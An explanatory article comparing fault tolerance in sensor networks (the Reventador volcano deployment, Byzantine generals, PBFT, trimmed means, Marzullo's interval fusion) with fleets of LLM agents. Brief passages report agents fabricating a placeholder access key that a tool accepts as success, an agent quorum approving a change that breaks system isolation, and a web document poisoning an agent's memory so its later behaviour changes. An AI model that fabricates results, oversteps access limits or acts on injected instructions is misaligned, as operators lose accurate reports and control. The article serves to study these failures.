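# Fault tolerance in sensor networks and in fleets of AI agents

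## What do sensor networks and AI agent fleets share, and what is a fault?

Fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep giving correct service while some of its parts are faulty. Engineers have worked on it for decades, first in single computers, then in groups of servers, and later in sensor networks, which are sets of small devices that measure something, communicate by radio and pool their readings. More recently, software companies have begun to run groups of AI agents. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) processes messages, selects actions and carries them out through tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A fleet is a set of LLM agents that exchange messages or share data while they work. Sensors, servers and agents are all nodes, meaning members of a network that send and receive messages.

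The classical results give the number of bad nodes a network can survive. They hold only under assumptions that engineers chose with sensors and servers in mind.

### A volcano and a theorem

In *Fidelity and Yield in a Volcano Monitoring Sensor Network* (2006), Werner-Allen, Lorincz and colleagues describe 16 sensor nodes they ran for 19 days in August 2005 on Reventador, an active volcano in Ecuador. Each node used two D-cell batteries, sampled ground motion and sound 100 times a second, and relayed its data from neighbour to neighbour toward a base station. Each node also compared two moving averages of its own signal and sent a report when their ratio crossed a threshold. Because a single node cannot tell an eruption from a local disturbance, the base station declared an event when 30% of the active nodes reported within ten seconds, or five when all 16 were running. It then downloaded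 the last minute of data from every node.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents running an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2. Using general tools and a shared database, the team reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, one that a computer can check step by step. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) reports that a smaller fleet wrote a 100,000-line compiler for about $20,000 over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, or roughly $10 a session. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a commercial fleet whose named agents split a task, coordinate on a shared message board and have a verifier check their work.

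In both sensor networks and fleets of AI agents, many cheap, fallible nodes each see part of the situation, exchange messages and produce one joint result. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison precise with four shared properties: nodes hold only local information, communicate by messages, work at the same time and make mistakes. In its experiment, teams of up to five agents worked through twenty programming subtasks. When the agents chose their own subtasks, some edited the same file at once and silently overwrote each other's work, as can happen in a database without locks. The median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4 when the experimenters assigned the subtasks beforehand.

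Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Servers exchange messages in fixed formats, but agents write to each other in ordinary language, which they can misread. Developers surveyed for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) reported misread messages between agents and tasks that waited on each other in a circle. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) adds that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must interact as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy.

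### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, words that everyday speech uses almost interchangeably. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for a long time, and an error can disappear before it does any harm, for example when a program overwrites the bad value.

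At Reventador, for example, the software that read the nodes' clocks occasionally returned a bogus time. The bug was the fault, the wrong time in a node's memory was the error, and the node failed when it passed that time on. The synchronisation protocol did not check incoming times, so one node's failure became an external fault for its neighbours. In one episode, the times on two nodes jumped several hours off and stayed wrong for four and a half hours, until a reboot. Cascades are possible because one component's failure can become the next component's fault.

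*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces the same chain in 95 failed runs of LLM agents. In 71 of them, the first thing to go wrong was the agents' understanding of the task, such as a plan, a fact sheet or a belief about what a web page showed. In 74 of the 95 runs, the agents kept the corrupted state and used it again. The study also found teams in which a manager agent gave its group a garbled or substituted task description, so the agents that answered never saw the real question and could have failed even with flawless reasoning.

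### From crashes to Byzantine faults

Theorists sort faults by what a broken node can do to the rest of the network. A crashed node stops and sends nothing more. A node with an omission fault skips some of its messages, and a node with a timing fault sends the right message too early or too late. A node with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way, including sending false messages and coordinating with other faulty nodes. The name comes from the Byzantine Generals Problem, which Leslie Lamport and colleagues posed in 1982.

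The fault classes are nested, since a crash is equivalent to omitting every later message and the Byzantine class includes all the others. A protocol that survives f Byzantine nodes therefore also survives f crashed ones, but the reverse is not always true. Avižienis and colleagues use "Byzantine" more narrowly, for failures that look different to different users. Deliberately sending different messages to different recipients in the same round is usually called equivocation.

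The milder fault classes apply to agents with little change. On Reventador, the node nearest the vent went silent after something, most likely a rock from an eruption, destroyed its antenna mast. The node was intact, but from the base station this looked like a crash. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), which analyses issue reports from agent software, includes crashes as well as hangs, in which an agent may produce no action. It also includes an omission, in which a model called a tool for asking a coworker a question but left out the argument that named the coworker. On timing, Mieczkowski and colleagues found that in teams with fixed assignments, the slowest agent lagged the average of the others by a median of 2.64 seconds per round. The lag fell to 1.42 seconds when faster agents could pick up unfinished work.

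Agents differ from servers in their Byzantine faults. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) classes an agent as Byzantine if it is an adversary, or if it follows the protocol but gives wrong answers because of limited ability or internal error. The other agents cannot tell these two kinds apart. In standard terminology, a node is honest if it follows the protocol, so an honest agent can be wrong. This rarely happens with servers, because an honest server that adds two numbers gets the right sum.

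Putting a fault in the wrong class can produce a system that doesn't tolerate it. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) classifies wrong model answers as crash faults because they are "incorrect but not adversarial", and so budgets 2f+1 agents for f faults where Byzantine consensus would require 3f+1. But a mistaken agent, unlike a crashed node, still sends messages. Protocols for crash faults assume every message that arrives is correct, so they can accept a confident wrong answer. A majority vote among 2f+1 agents may still work if a trusted program counts the votes and the right answers match, because the f+1 right answers then outnumber the f wrong ones, whether or not the wrong ones are adversarial.

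### How often do sensors give bad data?

Practitioners usually classify sensor faults by the pattern they leave in the data. *Sensor Faults*, by Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan, studies three such patterns. A stuck sensor reports the same value, far too high or too low, for many samples in a row. A spike is a sharp jump between two successive samples. In a noise fault, the variance of the readings rises for a time. The paper also describes calibration faults, including drift, in which the sensor's original calibration gradually becomes inaccurate. *Sensor Network Data Fault Types*, by Ni, Ramanathan and colleagues, gives a broader catalogue with examples from real deployments.

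Sensor faults have rough counterparts in agents. The closest to a stuck value is the retry loop, in which an agent repeats the same or an equivalent action until it hits a limit or the user steps in. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* counts 33 of them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists weaknesses of language models that can be matched to the other sensor faults. A fabricated answer resembles a spike, sensitivity to small changes in wording resembles noise, and losing track of a task over a long context resembles drift.

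These matches are loose because the agent faults can be harder to detect. A stuck sensor's readings have a standard deviation of zero, which a one-line rule will catch. A retry loop is easy to catch while the agent repeats itself word for word, but much harder once it rephrases. A fabrication often doesn't stand out the way a spike does. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes some failed runs in which an agent passed a placeholder to a tool instead of a real access key, and the tool reported success. Fabrications are closer to calibration faults, which can also look normal, since a badly calibrated thermometer still shows warm days and cool nights. Sharma and colleagues consider it an open problem to detect calibration faults without true values or a model of normal behaviour to compare against.

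They did measure how common the three simpler shapes are, in four real deployments.

| Deployment | Nodes and period | Spikes | Noise and stuck values |
|---|---|---|---|
| SensorScope weather stations | 64 stations, six months | about 0.01% of samples | none found |
| Intel laboratory, Berkeley | 54 nodes, February to April 2004 | six in total | 20–25% of samples |
| Great Duck Island | 15 nodes analysed, three months | about 1 in 2,000 for light sensors, fewer for others | rare, on two nodes |
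| Lake Fulmor buoys | 9 buoys, about a day | none found | 15–35% of samples on affected buoys |

Averaging these rows would be misleading because spikes are rare and brief, while noise and stuck values, once they set in, can ruin a fifth or a third of the data. Faults can also share a cause. In the Intel laboratory, the batteries of all the nodes ran down at about the same time, so the nodes failed together. The paper's introduction states that faults showed no correlation in space or time, but its conclusions make an exception for this dataset. The paper's method of checking one sensor against another could not be applied there because it assumes uncorrelated faults. On the lake, too, a fault in the same type of converter board affected four of the nine buoys.

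The study had no independent record of the true values, relied partly on visual inspection, and warns against general conclusions from four datasets. Its percentages also cover only readings that arrived. In the Intel laboratory, about half of all samples never reached the base station, so omission was a more common fault there than any kind of wrong value. The counts for agents are even harder to turn into rates, because they come from failed runs and bug reports and exclude successful runs.

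### What a network can promise

Let n be the number of nodes, and f the largest number of them that the designer assumes may be faulty. Consensus means that all honest nodes settle on the same value. Safety means that the protocol never decides anything wrong, and liveness means that it eventually decides something. Either is easy to achieve alone. For example, a protocol that never decides is safe. Validity is the condition that a decided value must satisfy, for example that an honest node proposed it. This rules out the useless protocol in which every node always answers "no eruption", but the decided value can still be false, because an honest node may have proposed something false.

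The Reventador network shows that a system can be safe but have poor liveness. The base station's rule works as a quorum, the number of matching votes that a protocol requires before it acts. With sixteen active nodes and a quorum of five, four faulty nodes cannot produce a false event by themselves, and Werner-Allen and colleagues found no false events in their records. But on the one day for which they had good comparison data, the network detected only about 5% of the events that its instruments should have picked up while it was running. They mainly attribute this to badly chosen thresholds in the nodes' detection software.

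The guarantees a protocol can provide also depend on timing. In a synchronous network, every message arrives within a known time limit. In an asynchronous network, messages may take arbitrarily long, so a node cannot distinguish a slow neighbour from a failed one. In a partially synchronous network, a time limit exists, but either its value is unknown or it holds only after some unknown moment.

### Six assumptions

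A guarantee in this field is a conditional theorem which says that the network is safe, live, or both if certain assumptions hold. When an assumption fails, the theorem is still true but no longer applies. Avižienis and colleagues describe two ways an assumption can fail. Components may fail in a way nobody assumed, or they may fail together when the designer assumed they would fail independently. The second happened on Reventador, when the operators sent a reboot command to repair the clocks. A software bug then made the nodes reboot repeatedly, and the whole network was down for three days. No sensible limit f on the number of faulty nodes would have covered this fault, because all sixteen nodes shared it. Average node uptime was 69% with that outage and 96% without it.

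Six assumptions bear most of the weight when engineers apply the classical results.

1. At most f nodes are faulty. Worst-case bounds for consensus, voting and filtering all start here.
2. Honest nodes compute correctly. Consensus needs this only for the steps of the protocol, such as counting votes and forwarding messages. Voting on answers and combining sensor readings need more: an honest node's answer must be right, or its reading must lie within a known margin of the truth.
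3. Failures have no shared cause that brings down more than f nodes. Designers rely on this when they choose f, and some voting theorems build a stronger version, full independence, into their premises.
4. Identities are fixed and countable. Quorums depend on this, and so do trimming filters, which discard the f highest and f lowest values before combining the rest. Neither works if one participant can pose as fifty.
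5. A message informs its receiver but cannot reprogram it. Any theorem with a fixed f needs this, because otherwise the set of faulty nodes can grow while the protocol runs. A sensor that receives a false reading still runs the same program afterwards. For an LLM agent, data and instructions arrive as the same kind of text, and Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes how a document from a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and alter its behaviour weeks later, in an unrelated session.
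6. Honest outputs can be compared. Consensus has to establish whether two values are equal, and a trimming filter has to put them in order. Two correct proofs of one theorem may not share a single line. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) objects that classical protocols treat answers as simply right or wrong, and cannot tell a wrong answer from one that suits its context.

Byzantine consensus tolerates up to f faulty nodes, even if they share a cause, a plan and a single controller. Independence matters when a designer has to justify the choice of f. For example, in a system with n = 16 and f = 5, each node might fail with a probability of 1%. If the nodes fail independently, the chance that six or more fail at once is about seven in a billion. If one shared bug causes all the failures, the chance is one in a hundred, and the theorem provides much less protection.

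Arguments that voting improves accuracy are different, because the theorem behind them assumes that voters make mistakes independently. If three voters are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single voter.

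## How can a network agree when some members lie?

At Reventador, the operators trusted a single base station to count the reports. Many systems have no central counter, or can't depend on one because it might fail. Their nodes have to agree by sending each other messages, so a faulty node can equivocate, which means giving different neighbours different values. This is usually called "lying", whether the cause is a loose wire or sabotage.

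### An aircraft computer

Engineers at the research institute SRI International ran into this problem in the 1970s while designing SIFT, a fault-tolerant computer for aircraft. Its processors had to agree on the time, sensor readings and diagnostic test results. As Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) recount in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, the team had "naively assumed" that simple majority voting would be enough.

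Taking the middle value does not always bring processors into agreement when one of them is faulty. Suppose three processors exchange altitude readings and each adopts the middle value. Processor A reads 100 metres and B reads 102. The faulty processor C sends 98 to A and 104 to B. A now has 98, 100 and 102 and adopts 100, while B has 100, 102 and 104 and adopts 102. The two working processors are still 2 metres apart, although both followed the same rule. According to Lamport's notes on the paper by Pease and colleagues, people generally assumed before 1980 that three processors could tolerate one faulty one.

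*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retold the problem as a story about an army. Lamport wanted a story because he had noticed how much attention another computing puzzle got for featuring dining philosophers. He writes in notes on the paper that the generals were Albanian at first, until a colleague pointed out that real Albanians might read it.

In the story, a commander sends an order to n − 1 lieutenants. Any of them may be a traitor, including the commander. A solution must meet two conditions:

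1. All honest lieutenants settle on the same order.
2. If the commander is honest, they settle on the order that the commander sent.

Condition 1 is agreement and condition 2 is validity. A solution for one commander also works for a whole network, because the nodes can take turns as commander, each sending its own reading. Every honest node then holds the same list of n values, and the entry for each honest node is the value that node sent. Pease and colleagues call this interactive consistency. The honest nodes can then apply any fixed rule to the list, such as taking the median, and get the same result without finding out who is faulty.

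### Why three nodes cannot survive one liar

Let A be the commander and B and C the lieutenants. After A sends its order, B and C tell each other what they received. Three possible runs follow.

- In run 1, A is honest and orders an attack. C is faulty and tells B that the order was to retreat. B must attack, because condition 2 requires B to follow an honest commander.
- In run 2, A is faulty. It sends "attack" to B and "retreat" to C, and C truthfully tells B that its order was to retreat.
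- In run 3, A is honest and orders a retreat. B is faulty and tells C that the order was to attack. C must retreat.

B receives "attack" from A and a report of "retreat" from C in both run 1 and run 2, so it must attack in run 2 as it does in run 1. C receives the same messages in run 2 as in run 3, so it retreats. Both lieutenants are honest in run 2, yet one attacks and the other retreats, which violates condition 1.

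More rounds of messages don't help, because the faulty node can keep its lies consistent in every round. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be "very suspicious" of informal arguments like this one, because they have seen equally plausible proofs of false results. The 1980 paper gives a rigorous proof. It constructs the three runs message by message, including every level of nested report such as "B told C that A told B", and shows that the views match even if the exchange never ends.

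In general, a network needs at least 3f + 1 nodes in total to tolerate f faulty ones. Suppose that some protocol could do it with 3f nodes. Three computers could then run that protocol by simulating f nodes each. If one computer failed, it would corrupt at most f simulated nodes, which the protocol tolerates by assumption. The three computers would therefore tolerate one liar, which is impossible. Approximate agreement, such as attack times within ten minutes of each other, requires just as many nodes.

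### Four nodes, one liar, two rounds

With four nodes the problem has a simple solution. In round 1, A sends its value to B, C and D. In round 2, each of the three forwards the value it received to the other two. Each now has three versions of A's value, one directly from A and two from the other two nodes, and adopts the majority value. If there is no majority, it adopts a default fixed in advance.

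The table shows three cases, in each of which an honest A would send the value 7. Each list gives the values that B, C and D, in that order, claim to have received from A.

| Faulty node | A sends to B, C, D | B's list | C's list | D's list | Honest lieutenants adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 7, 7, 7 | 7, 7, 2 | 7, 7, 9 | (faulty) | 7 |
| A | 7, 7, 2 | 7, 7, 2 | 7, 7, 2 | 7, 7, 2 | 7 |
| A | 7, 2, 9 | 7, 2, 9 | 7, 2, 9 | 7, 2, 9 | the default |

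When D is faulty, B and C each have two correct values against one false one. When A is faulty, B, C and D all relay honestly, because the network allows for only one liar. Their three lists are therefore identical, and they reach the same decision whatever A sent. With three nodes, each lieutenant has only two values, and if these conflict, there is no majority.

For larger f, the protocol is recursive. Each lieutenant relays the commander's value by acting as the commander in a smaller copy of the protocol, built for f − 1 faults and run among the n − 1 lieutenants. With n = 3f + 1, there are 3f lieutenants. If the original commander is faulty, at most f − 1 of the lieutenants are, and 3f is more than 3(f − 1), so the smaller protocol works and every honest lieutenant gets the same list of values. If the original commander is honest, at least 2f of the lieutenants are honest too. A separate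 induction shows that their relayed values arrive unchanged, so the right value has a majority.

Distributing one value this way takes many messages. The last round alone takes (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1), which is 6 for four nodes with one liar, 120 for seven nodes with two, and 3,024 for ten nodes with three.

The proof also requires that every message arrives as sent, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can tell when an expected message is missing. Engineers can meet the first requirement by counting a broken line between two nodes as one of the f faults. The second requires something like fixed wires, so that a faulty node can't pose as an honest one. The third requires clocks that stay roughly in step and a time limit on messages, which together make the network synchronous.

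### What signatures change

The three-node argument depends on C's ability to misquote A. If nodes sign their messages, and anybody can check a signature but nobody can forge an honest node's, then C can no longer invent an order to retreat in run 1. In run 2, A can still send two different orders, but when B and C exchange them, both see A's signature on each order, which proves that A equivocated. B and C then hold the same two orders, so a shared rule such as "if in doubt, retreat" gives them the same decision.

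In the general protocol, a lieutenant that receives a new order signs it and passes it on, until the order carries f + 1 signatures. At least one of those signers must be honest, and that signer has already made sure everyone else gets the order. The protocol works for any number of traitors.

That result applies to a broadcast from one sender. A network that must reach a single decision from everyone's inputs usually needs a stronger form of validity, which requires that if all honest nodes start with the same value, they decide on that value. Even with signatures, this takes an honest majority, n ≥ 2f + 1. Suppose two of four sensor nodes report an eruption, the other two report quiet, and all four follow the protocol exactly. If the "quiet" pair is faulty and made up its input, the honest pair is unanimous and must decide "eruption". If the "eruption" pair is the faulty one, the other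 pair must decide "quiet". The messages are the same in both cases, so each pair has to decide for its own value, and if all four nodes happen to be honest, they disagree. Signatures can't prevent this because no node forged a message. According to Lamport's notes on the 1980 paper, 2f + 1 processors are enough with signatures.

According to the notes, many engineers used 3f + 1 processors where 2f + 1 would have been enough, because they assumed that signatures required full cryptography and ruled it out as too much computation. Aircraft processors need protection from random malfunction, and a signature that provides this takes little computation. One example in the 1982 paper multiplies the message by a secret odd number, modulo P, where P is a large power of two. A malfunctioning processor without the secret would produce the right signature with a probability of about 1/P. Protection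 against an intelligent attacker does require full cryptography.

### Rounds and missing links

With or without signatures, these protocols take f + 1 rounds, and Lamport and colleagues credit Fischer and Lynch with a proof that no protocol can guarantee to finish in fewer. If the signed protocol stopped after f rounds, f traitors could pass an order among themselves, each adding a signature, and reveal it to a single honest node in the last round. That node would have no time to tell the others. Without signatures, each additional fault to be tolerated requires three more nodes and one more round.

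So far every node could reach every other directly. In a sensor network, readings often have to pass through neighbours, and a faulty neighbour can alter them. Agreement then also depends on the network's connectivity, κ, the smallest number of nodes whose removal cuts the network into pieces. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, give the classical requirement as n ≥ 3f + 1 and f < κ/2. The second condition means that κ is at least 2f + 1, so any two nodes without a direct link have at least 2f + 1 separate paths between them. At most f of these paths run through a liar, so the receiver can take a majority over the copies that arrive.

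This condition is hard to meet. A chain of nodes that pass readings along has κ = 1, so without signatures it can't tolerate a single liar, however long it is. With signatures, a relay can block a message but can't change it, so the honest nodes only need to form a connected network among themselves.

### When messages have no time limit

The internet and many radio networks have no firm limit on how long a message can take to arrive. In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus in such an asynchronous network if even one node may crash. This holds even when no node lies and every message arrives intact.

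Their proof examines when the network's decision becomes fixed. A state of the network is open if the nodes could still decide either 0 or 1, depending on the order in which messages arrive. At least one starting state must be open. We can line up possible inputs from "every node has 0" to "every node has 1", changing one node's input at a time. The outcome is 0 at one end and 1 at the other. If no starting state were open, two neighbouring states in this line would have different outcomes, although they differ only in one node's input. If that node crashed before sending anything, the remaining nodes couldn't distinguish the two states, yet they would have to decide differently, which is impossible.

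The remaining step is to show that the state can stay open forever. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson show that for any message waiting for delivery, some order of events delivers it and leaves the state open. If no such order existed, the outcome would at some point depend on a single step by a single node. If that node crashed then, the others could neither decide without it nor safely wait for it, because they cannot tell a crashed node from a slow one. Repeating the argument gives a schedule that eventually delivers every message and still prevents a decision.

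The theorem rules out a guarantee, and the unlucky schedule may be very rare in practice. Designers get around it by giving up one of its premises. They can build a synchronous network, as the SIFT engineers did. They can let nodes toss coins, so that under any schedule fixed in advance, the probability that the network is still undecided shrinks toward zero over time. Or, like most practical systems, they can assume partial synchrony, which Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1984) introduced in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*. Protocols that assume it are always safe, and they make progress once message delays stay within a bound.

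### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

A file server or bank ledger has to process a long series of requests, so agreeing on a single decision is of little use. State machine replication is the standard way to make such a service fault-tolerant. Each node runs a full copy of the service. The copies start in the same state and are deterministic, meaning the same request in the same state always has the same result. If the honest nodes agree on the order of requests, their copies stay identical.

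Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, describe a protocol for this that tolerates f Byzantine nodes out of 3f + 1 and does not rely on timing for safety. One node, the primary, proposes the order, and the others are backups. A request goes through these steps:

1. A client sends the request to the primary.
2. The primary gives it a sequence number and sends this proposal to the backups (the "pre-prepare" phase).
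3. Each backup that accepts the proposal sends a matching message to all the other nodes ("prepare"). The proposal and 2f matching messages from different backups together make a quorum of 2f + 1.
4. Each node that has this quorum announces it to all the others ("commit"). Once a node has 2f + 1 such announcements, and has dealt with all earlier requests, it executes the request and replies to the client.
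5. The client accepts a result when f + 1 nodes have sent it the same one, since at least one of them must be honest.

The protocol needs 3f + 1 nodes to tolerate f faulty ones, even though nodes sign their messages, because there is no limit on how long a message can take. The faulty nodes may never reply, so a node can't wait for more than n − f replies, where n is the total number of nodes. But the f nodes that haven't replied may be honest and merely slow, which signatures can't reveal. In that case, f of the replies came from faulty nodes and only n − 2f from honest ones. For the honest replies to outnumber the faulty ones, n − 2f must be greater than f, so n must be greater than 3f.

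Safety depends on any two quorums sharing at least one honest node. Two quorums of 2f + 1 contain 4f + 2 votes between them, but the network has only 3f + 1 nodes, so at least (4f + 2) − (3f + 1) = f + 1 nodes must belong to both. At most f of these are faulty, so at least one is honest. An honest node never backs two different requests for the same sequence number under the same primary, so two conflicting requests can't both get a quorum. For example, any two quorums of three share at least two nodes when n = 4, and any two quorums of 11 share at least six when n = 16 and f = 5.

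At Reventador, reports from five of the sixteen nodes were enough, and two groups of five might have no nodes in common. Without the base station, some nodes could have collected five reports of an eruption while others collected five reports of no eruption.

The commit phase protects against the primary failing. A node with a prepare quorum has proof that no other request can get the same number under the current primary, but other nodes may not have this proof yet, so a new primary could give the number to a different request. After a commit quorum, at least f + 1 honest nodes have the proof. Only 2f nodes are outside this group, and a new primary must collect messages from 2f + 1 nodes before taking over, so at least one message comes from an honest node with the proof.

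The protocol can make progress only if message delays do not grow without limit. Castro and Liskov call this a weak assumption that probably holds in any real system whose operators eventually repair the network. They used the protocol to build a replicated file service, which ran only 3% slower than an ordinary, unreplicated one on a standard benchmark. This result greatly weakened the old objection that Byzantine protocols were too slow to use.

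Other assumptions are harder to meet. Castro and Liskov assume that nodes fail independently. They say that, with a deliberate attacker, this would require each node to have different code, a different operating system, a different root password and a different administrator. They also assume that nodes are deterministic, but LLM agents usually pick their words partly at random. Agents can still use such a protocol to agree on the order of their messages, but two agents with the same log may then act differently.

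### Faults that split healthy computers

*Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, 2003) describes Byzantine faults in real systems. Designers had often dismissed such faults as purely theoretical because hardware has no intent to deceive. The paper defines a Byzantine fault as any fault that presents different symptoms to different observers. This definition requires no malice and is close to the narrow sense that Avižienis and colleagues use. The research group RVS summarises one case from the paper, in which a series of incidents in the digital control system of a major fly-by-wire airliner almost led to the grounding of every aircraft of that type.

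Experiments on TTP/C, a data bus developed for cars with electronic controls, show how such a fault works. Researchers bombarded one of its controller chips with heavy ions, which flipped bits in the chip's memory. According to NASA's *Test Stories*, some of these errors made the chip send its messages slightly too early or too late. Chips with slightly fast clocks accepted an early message, and chips with slower clocks rejected it. The network then split into two groups that stopped communicating with each other. TTP/C had a safeguard that shut down the minority group, but the safeguard failed when the faulty chip was in the majority and kept sending, and in several runs the whole system went down.

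The best-documented case came later, on 13 May 2008, when technicians were loading fuel into a space shuttle for mission STS-124. One of the shuttle's four main computers began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer disagreed with all the rest, and while the engineers were looking for the cause, the last two began to disagree with each other. All four computers were working properly. The fault was a cracked diode in a unit that sent them data over a shared line. The crack weakened some bits, and whether a computer could still read them depended on the sensitivity of its receiver.

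Computers on the same wire can therefore receive different data. Lamport and colleagues had described this mechanism in 1982: a marginal signal that some processors interpret as 0 and others as 1. According to NASA, four computers were enough to tolerate the fault, but the designers of the software that managed them had not handled this kind of fault correctly. One more round of messages, in which the computers sent each other what they had received, would have given all four the same data.

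Few organisations publish such faults, so it is difficult to say how often they happen. *Murphy Was an Optimist* (Driscoll) argues that engineers cannot rely on intuition to judge this. A typical designer halfway through a career has less than 5,000 hours of hands-on experience with a system, while safety rules may allow only one failure in ten million to a billion hours, so a fault that none of the designers has ever seen can still be far too common. Another suspected case occurred in June 2020, when all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 shut down as it landed at Taipei, and the aircraft stopped ten metres from the end of the runway. *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?* (Daniels, 2022) attributes the shutdown to the Byzantine generals problem.

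### Agreement on a false value

None of these protocols checks whether the agreed value is true. If an honest thermometer has drifted and sends 15 degrees when the air is at 10, every honest node in a correct protocol records 15.

Lamport and colleagues also wanted to guarantee that a few traitors couldn't make the generals adopt a "bad plan", but they found this hard to formalise and didn't try. They observe instead that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the honest generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan could be called bad. That is reasonable for a choice between attack and retreat, but much less so for a question of fact. Suppose that a volcano is erupting, and that eleven honest sensor nodes out of sixteen split six to five in favour of "eruption". The five faulty nodes can turn this into ten to six for "quiet", and the nodes then agree on the wrong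 answer.

When AI agents vote, even honest nodes can be wrong, because their votes are judgements. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a group of agents that must approve changes to a company's computing infrastructure. An operator asks for a service account to get write access to a live system. Every agent examines the same evidence, votes once, signs correctly and answers in time. A quorum approves the change, which breaks the isolation that the rules were meant to protect between two parts of the system. No node is Byzantine in the sense of breaking the protocol, and consensus works as the theorem guarantees.

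The 1982 paper recommends redundant sources when an input may be unreliable. A missile defence system, for instance, should have several radars as well as several computers. The computers still have to agree on what each radar reported. They then need a rule for combining the readings into one number, because the readings differ even when every radar is working.

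## How can readings from faulty or hijacked sensors be combined safely?

Suppose five thermometers in a room read 20, 21, 22, 23 and 100 degrees. Their average is 37.2, far from all five readings. A trimming filter that discards the highest and lowest readings leaves 21, 22 and 23, which average 22. Byzantine consensus would not help, because it makes honest nodes agree on the same five readings, and they would all still compute an average of 37.2.

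### How much bad data a rule can take

*Resilient Aggregation in Sensor Networks* (Wagner, 2004) describes a building whose air conditioning turns on when the average room temperature passes a threshold. An occupant who wants the building cooler holds a cigarette lighter under one sensor. With n sensors, adding nδ degrees to one reading raises the average by δ, so in a building with 50 sensors, an extra 100 degrees at one of them raises the average by 2. The weakness is the use of the average, and encryption can't fix it because the heated sensor correctly reports the temperature of the air around it.

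Wagner measures this weakness by the breakdown point, a concept from robust statistics, which studies estimates made from partly corrupted data. A rule's breakdown point is the fraction of readings that an attacker must control to push the result as far as they like. In a large network it is zero for the average, the sum, the minimum and the maximum. It is 5% for a mean that drops the top and bottom 5% of readings, and 50% for the median. No sensible rule can exceed 50%, because if half the sensors report 20 degrees and the other half report 1,000, nobody can tell from the readings alone which half is wrong.

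Discarding the f highest and f lowest of n readings and averaging the rest works if at most f readings are bad and n is at least 2f + 1. If a bad reading survives, at most f − 1 of the f discarded high readings can be bad, so at least one honest reading is as high or higher. By the same argument, at least one honest reading is as low or lower. Every surviving reading therefore lies within the range of the honest readings, and so does the average of the survivors.

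An attacker can still move the result within the range of the correct readings. If the fifth thermometer should have read 20, the correct trimmed mean would have been 21, so the false 100 shifted it by one degree. Robust rules are also somewhat less accurate when nobody attacks. For normally distributed noise, the typical error of the median is about 1.25 times that of the average, so a network using the median needs about 57% more sensors to get the same accuracy.

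A simpler defence is to clip every reading to a plausible range. With a range of 0 to 50 degrees, the reading of 100 counts as 50 and the average falls from 37.2 to 27.2. Wagner considers this unsatisfactory, because a wide range leaves the attacker a lot of power and a narrow one makes the network less informative. Counts are more robust, since k hijacked nodes can change a count of yes-or-no reports by at most k. The base station's quorum at Reventador was such a count.

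### Fusing intervals

A trimmed mean ignores how accurate each sensor is. Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, uses this information by turning each reading into an interval. A thermometer that reads 21 and is accurate to within one degree gives the interval [20, 22]. A sensor is correct if its interval contains the true value and is no wider than its specification allows. To combine n intervals of which at most f are wrong, the algorithm does the following:

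1. It sorts the endpoints of all the intervals.
2. It moves through them from low to high, counting how many intervals contain the current point.
3. It records the lowest and the highest point that lie in at least n − f intervals.
4. It returns the interval between these two points.

The true value lies in every correct interval, and at least n − f intervals are correct. A point that lies in fewer than n − f intervals therefore can't be the true value.

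If four sensors report the intervals [20, 22], [21, 23], [21.5, 22.5] and [30, 31], and f = 1, the algorithm looks for points in at least three of them. The count reaches one at 20, two at 21 and three at 21.5, then falls back to two just after 22. The result is [21.5, 22], which is half as wide as the narrowest input. The interval [30, 31] doesn't overlap the result, so the fourth sensor must be faulty. This check misses a faulty sensor whose interval overlaps the result.

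How wide the result can get depends on the share of faulty sensors:

- If f is less than n/2, the result is no wider than the (2f + 1)th narrowest input.
- If f is less than n/3, it is no wider than the interval of some correct sensor.
- If f is n/2 or more, it can be wider than any input, without limit.

The bound for f < n/2 is weaker because the input interval it refers to may come from a faulty sensor. Suppose two correct sensors report [20, 21] and [21, 22], and a faulty one reports [0, 100]. With f = 1, the algorithm returns the range of points that lie in at least two intervals, which is [20, 22], twice as wide as either correct interval. If a fourth, correct sensor reports [20.5, 21.5], the points must lie in at least three intervals, and the algorithm returns [20.5, 21.5].

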